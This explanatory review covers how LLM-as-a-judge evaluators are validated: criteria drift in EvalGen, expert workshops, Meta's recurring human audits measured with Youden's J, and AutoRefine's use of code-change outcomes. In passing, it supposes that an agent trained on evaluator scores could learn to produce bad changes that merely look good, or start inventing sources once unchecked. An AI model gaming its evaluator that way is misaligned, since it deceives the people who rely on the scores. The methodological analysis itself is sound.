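A judge's standard sometimes changes before the evaluator is finished. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) presents EvalGen, a tool that helps developers create evaluators. A language model suggests criteria, which the developer can edit, and then writes several checks for each one. Meanwhile, the developer grades a sample of outputs as good or bad. The tool keeps the checks that best match those grades.

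Shankar and colleagues watched nine professionals use the tool on a task adapted from a real product. The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading also helped them work out their criteria. Even those who started by grading kept refining their criteria, and some changed earlier grades. The researchers call this *criteria drift*. They conclude that nobody can settle the criteria completely before seeing outputs, because some criteria depend on what the outputs contain.

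Suppose an expert is grading 300 legal memos and first notices one that relies on a repealed law at memo 200. She fails it and every later memo with the same fault. If she had already passed five such memos without noticing, the training data would contain two standards, with nothing to indicate which is current. Grading all 300 again would double the cost. Searching the first 199 for the fault and having her regrade only the memos that have it would cost less.

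*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) followed a university team for 12 weeks as it built a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching. The team's three developers drafted criteria for an LLM judge and revised them with teaching experts in three 90-minute workshops. The experts made the criteria more descriptive but changed little else, partly because they could not edit a criterion and immediately see how the scores changed. Some also found it hard to remember that they were assessing the criteria and not the chatbot.

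The team had planned for the experts to rate the chatbot's answers too. This meant reading each conversation in full, deciding which criteria applied, and giving a rating and a justification for each. The work proved too tedious, so the developers took it over. They believed the workshops had taught them how the experts would apply the criteria. They then adjusted the LLM judge's instructions until its rankings were closer to the experts' and their own.

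The evaluator therefore learned partly from what the developers thought the experts would say. Stiennon and colleagues also used a substitute for the judgement they wanted, but they measured how often their hired readers agreed with them. Szymanski and colleagues report no such comparison between the developers and the experts.

The developers also doubted the value of criteria on which most answers scored perfectly, because these did not help them tell two models apart. Dropping such a criterion could be a mistake if the scores are later used for training, because a model that never invents sources now might start once the evaluator stops checking.

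The study covers one small team and ended before the chatbot went into use. It can't establish how common these shortcuts are, but an observer who attends the daily meetings is more likely to notice them than a company writing about its own system.

### Recurring human audits

*Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes the assessment of a group of AI agents at Meta that answer customers on behalf of businesses. When a conversation goes wrong, Meta needs to know whether the agent made a mistake or the business never supplied the necessary information. A panel of automated evaluators checks for particular faults, and fixed rules combine their verdicts.

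For each sampled conversation, a human reviewer and the evaluator give separate verdicts. If they agree, their verdict stands. Otherwise, a stronger reviewer sees both verdicts and the evaluator's reasoning, and decides. Top annotators audit a sample of these decisions, and experts can overrule them. The first reviewer doesn't see the evaluator's verdict, so can't simply follow it. But if both make the same mistake, the case never reaches the stronger reviewer.

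Luo and Gao measure fidelity with Youden's J, the share of faulty conversations the evaluator catches minus the share of good ones it wrongly flags. Over successive audits, J rose considerably for both kinds of fault:

| Audit | Mistakes by the agent | Missing business information |
|---|---|---|
| First | −0.022 | 0.299 |
| Second | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| Third | 0.33 | 0.518 |
| Last | 0.550 | 0.686 |
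| Human comparison at the last audit | 0.611 | 0.553 |

The evaluator had been in use for more than a year before the first audit, which found that it was no better than chance at detecting the agents' mistakes, although each of its parts had seemed acceptable. The rules for combining the parts could explain some of the discrepancy, because a conversation counts as an agent's mistake if any check finds a fault. If ten independent checks each wrongly flag 5% of good conversations, together they flag about 40%. Even if together they caught 70% of the bad ones, J would be only 0.3. A developer should therefore audit the final verdict as well as each part.

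A low J also makes real progress look smaller. If the evaluator's error rates stayed constant, a fall of 10 percentage points in the agents' mistakes would appear as a fall of 2.2 points at the second audit's J and 5.5 points at the last audit's.

The audits can't show what caused the improvement. During the same months, the company revised its guidelines, released new versions of the evaluator and retrained its reviewers, and the set of audited conversations also changed. The human reviewers improved too, but by less. Luo and Gao say that their studies are observational and lack a controlled comparison.

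Luo and Gao also report that scores were mostly flat for ten more weeks after the period of rapid improvement, and that the evaluator lost about two fifths of its earlier gain in detecting missing information. After that, the human reviewers' labels matched the audit's on every measure. Luo and Gao treat this as a failure of measurement, not as proof that the reviewers had become perfect. The audit can measure the reviewers' errors only if its own labels are independent of theirs.

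The company keeps two kinds of gold set. One is fixed, and developers use it to check that a new version of the evaluator has not become worse. The company adds new cases from resolved disagreements to the other and uses it to test the human reviewers, sometimes without their knowledge. These tests led the company to reassign reviewers more than 70 times. After a disagreement, the company may also correct the label or the written guidelines, so the gold set changes with the standard. Scores from before and after such a change are comparable only if someone relabels the old cases.

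### Outcomes as labels

Some work produces human judgements without anyone having to ask for them. For example, programmers accept or abandon the code changes that an AI agent proposes, and an evaluator can learn from those decisions. *AutoRefine*, a system developed at Meta (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026), uses such outcomes to rewrite an LLM judge's instructions.

The outcomes are noisy, because a team may abandon a sound change when it duplicates other work or priorities shift. A second language model therefore reviews each training case, seeing the same information as the evaluator plus the outcome. It explains the outcome if it can and discards the case if it can't. Another model compares these explanations with the evaluator's mistakes and proposes new instructions. Every new reason to reject a change must come with a new reason to accept one, which prevents the evaluator from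 becoming steadily harsher.

The researchers first tried the rewriting step with outcomes from software tests, which were reliable enough to use without filtering. On 85 held-out tasks, rewriting raised agreement with the tests from 0.36 to 0.60 on Scott's pi, a measure similar to kappa. They then used the full method to update an evaluator for an agent that makes code run faster. On 17 recent changes held back from training, agreement with the programmers' decisions rose from 0.16 to 0.51. On 16 changes from older versions of the agent's workflow, the old evaluator scored 0.50 and the new one −0.02. Both samples are tiny, and the 95% interval for the gain on recent changes runs from 0 to 0.74. Still, the old evaluator did better than the new one on older changes and worse on recent ones, which suggests that it had become outdated because the agent's work had changed.

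Most of the improvement came from accepting good changes. On a larger set of 43 recent changes, some of which were used to select the final instructions, the new evaluator accepted 18 of the 20 that programmers had merged, up from 12. It caught only 12 of the 23 they had abandoned, up from 11.

The filter has a similar weakness. When Shahidi and colleagues deliberately reversed a quarter of the labels, it discarded 13 of 24 good changes marked as bad, but only 3 of 22 bad changes marked as good. Keeping bad changes marked as good is the more worrying error if the evaluator's scores will train the agent, because the agent could learn to produce bad changes that look good.

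Outcomes can also contain information that experts miss. In one test, two teams of engineers examined 25 code changes that had failed hidden tests, without knowing the results. One team identified two as incorrect and the other identified three. More of their verdicts would have given the evaluator mostly wrong labels. However, the filter had discarded these cases because nothing in the code explained the failure. Shahidi and colleagues recommend treating a high discard rate as a sign that the evaluator needs more information, such as test results, instead of better instructions.

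Outcomes become less trustworthy once the evaluator can influence them. Programmers may abandon a change because the evaluator rejected it, and their decision then becomes a label that confirms the rejection. Shahidi and colleagues checked for this and found that 36 of the 43 recent changes dated from before the programmers' workflow included the old evaluator's verdicts, and the gain was slightly larger on those 36. A developer could keep collecting independent labels by hiding the evaluator's verdict on a random sample of changes.
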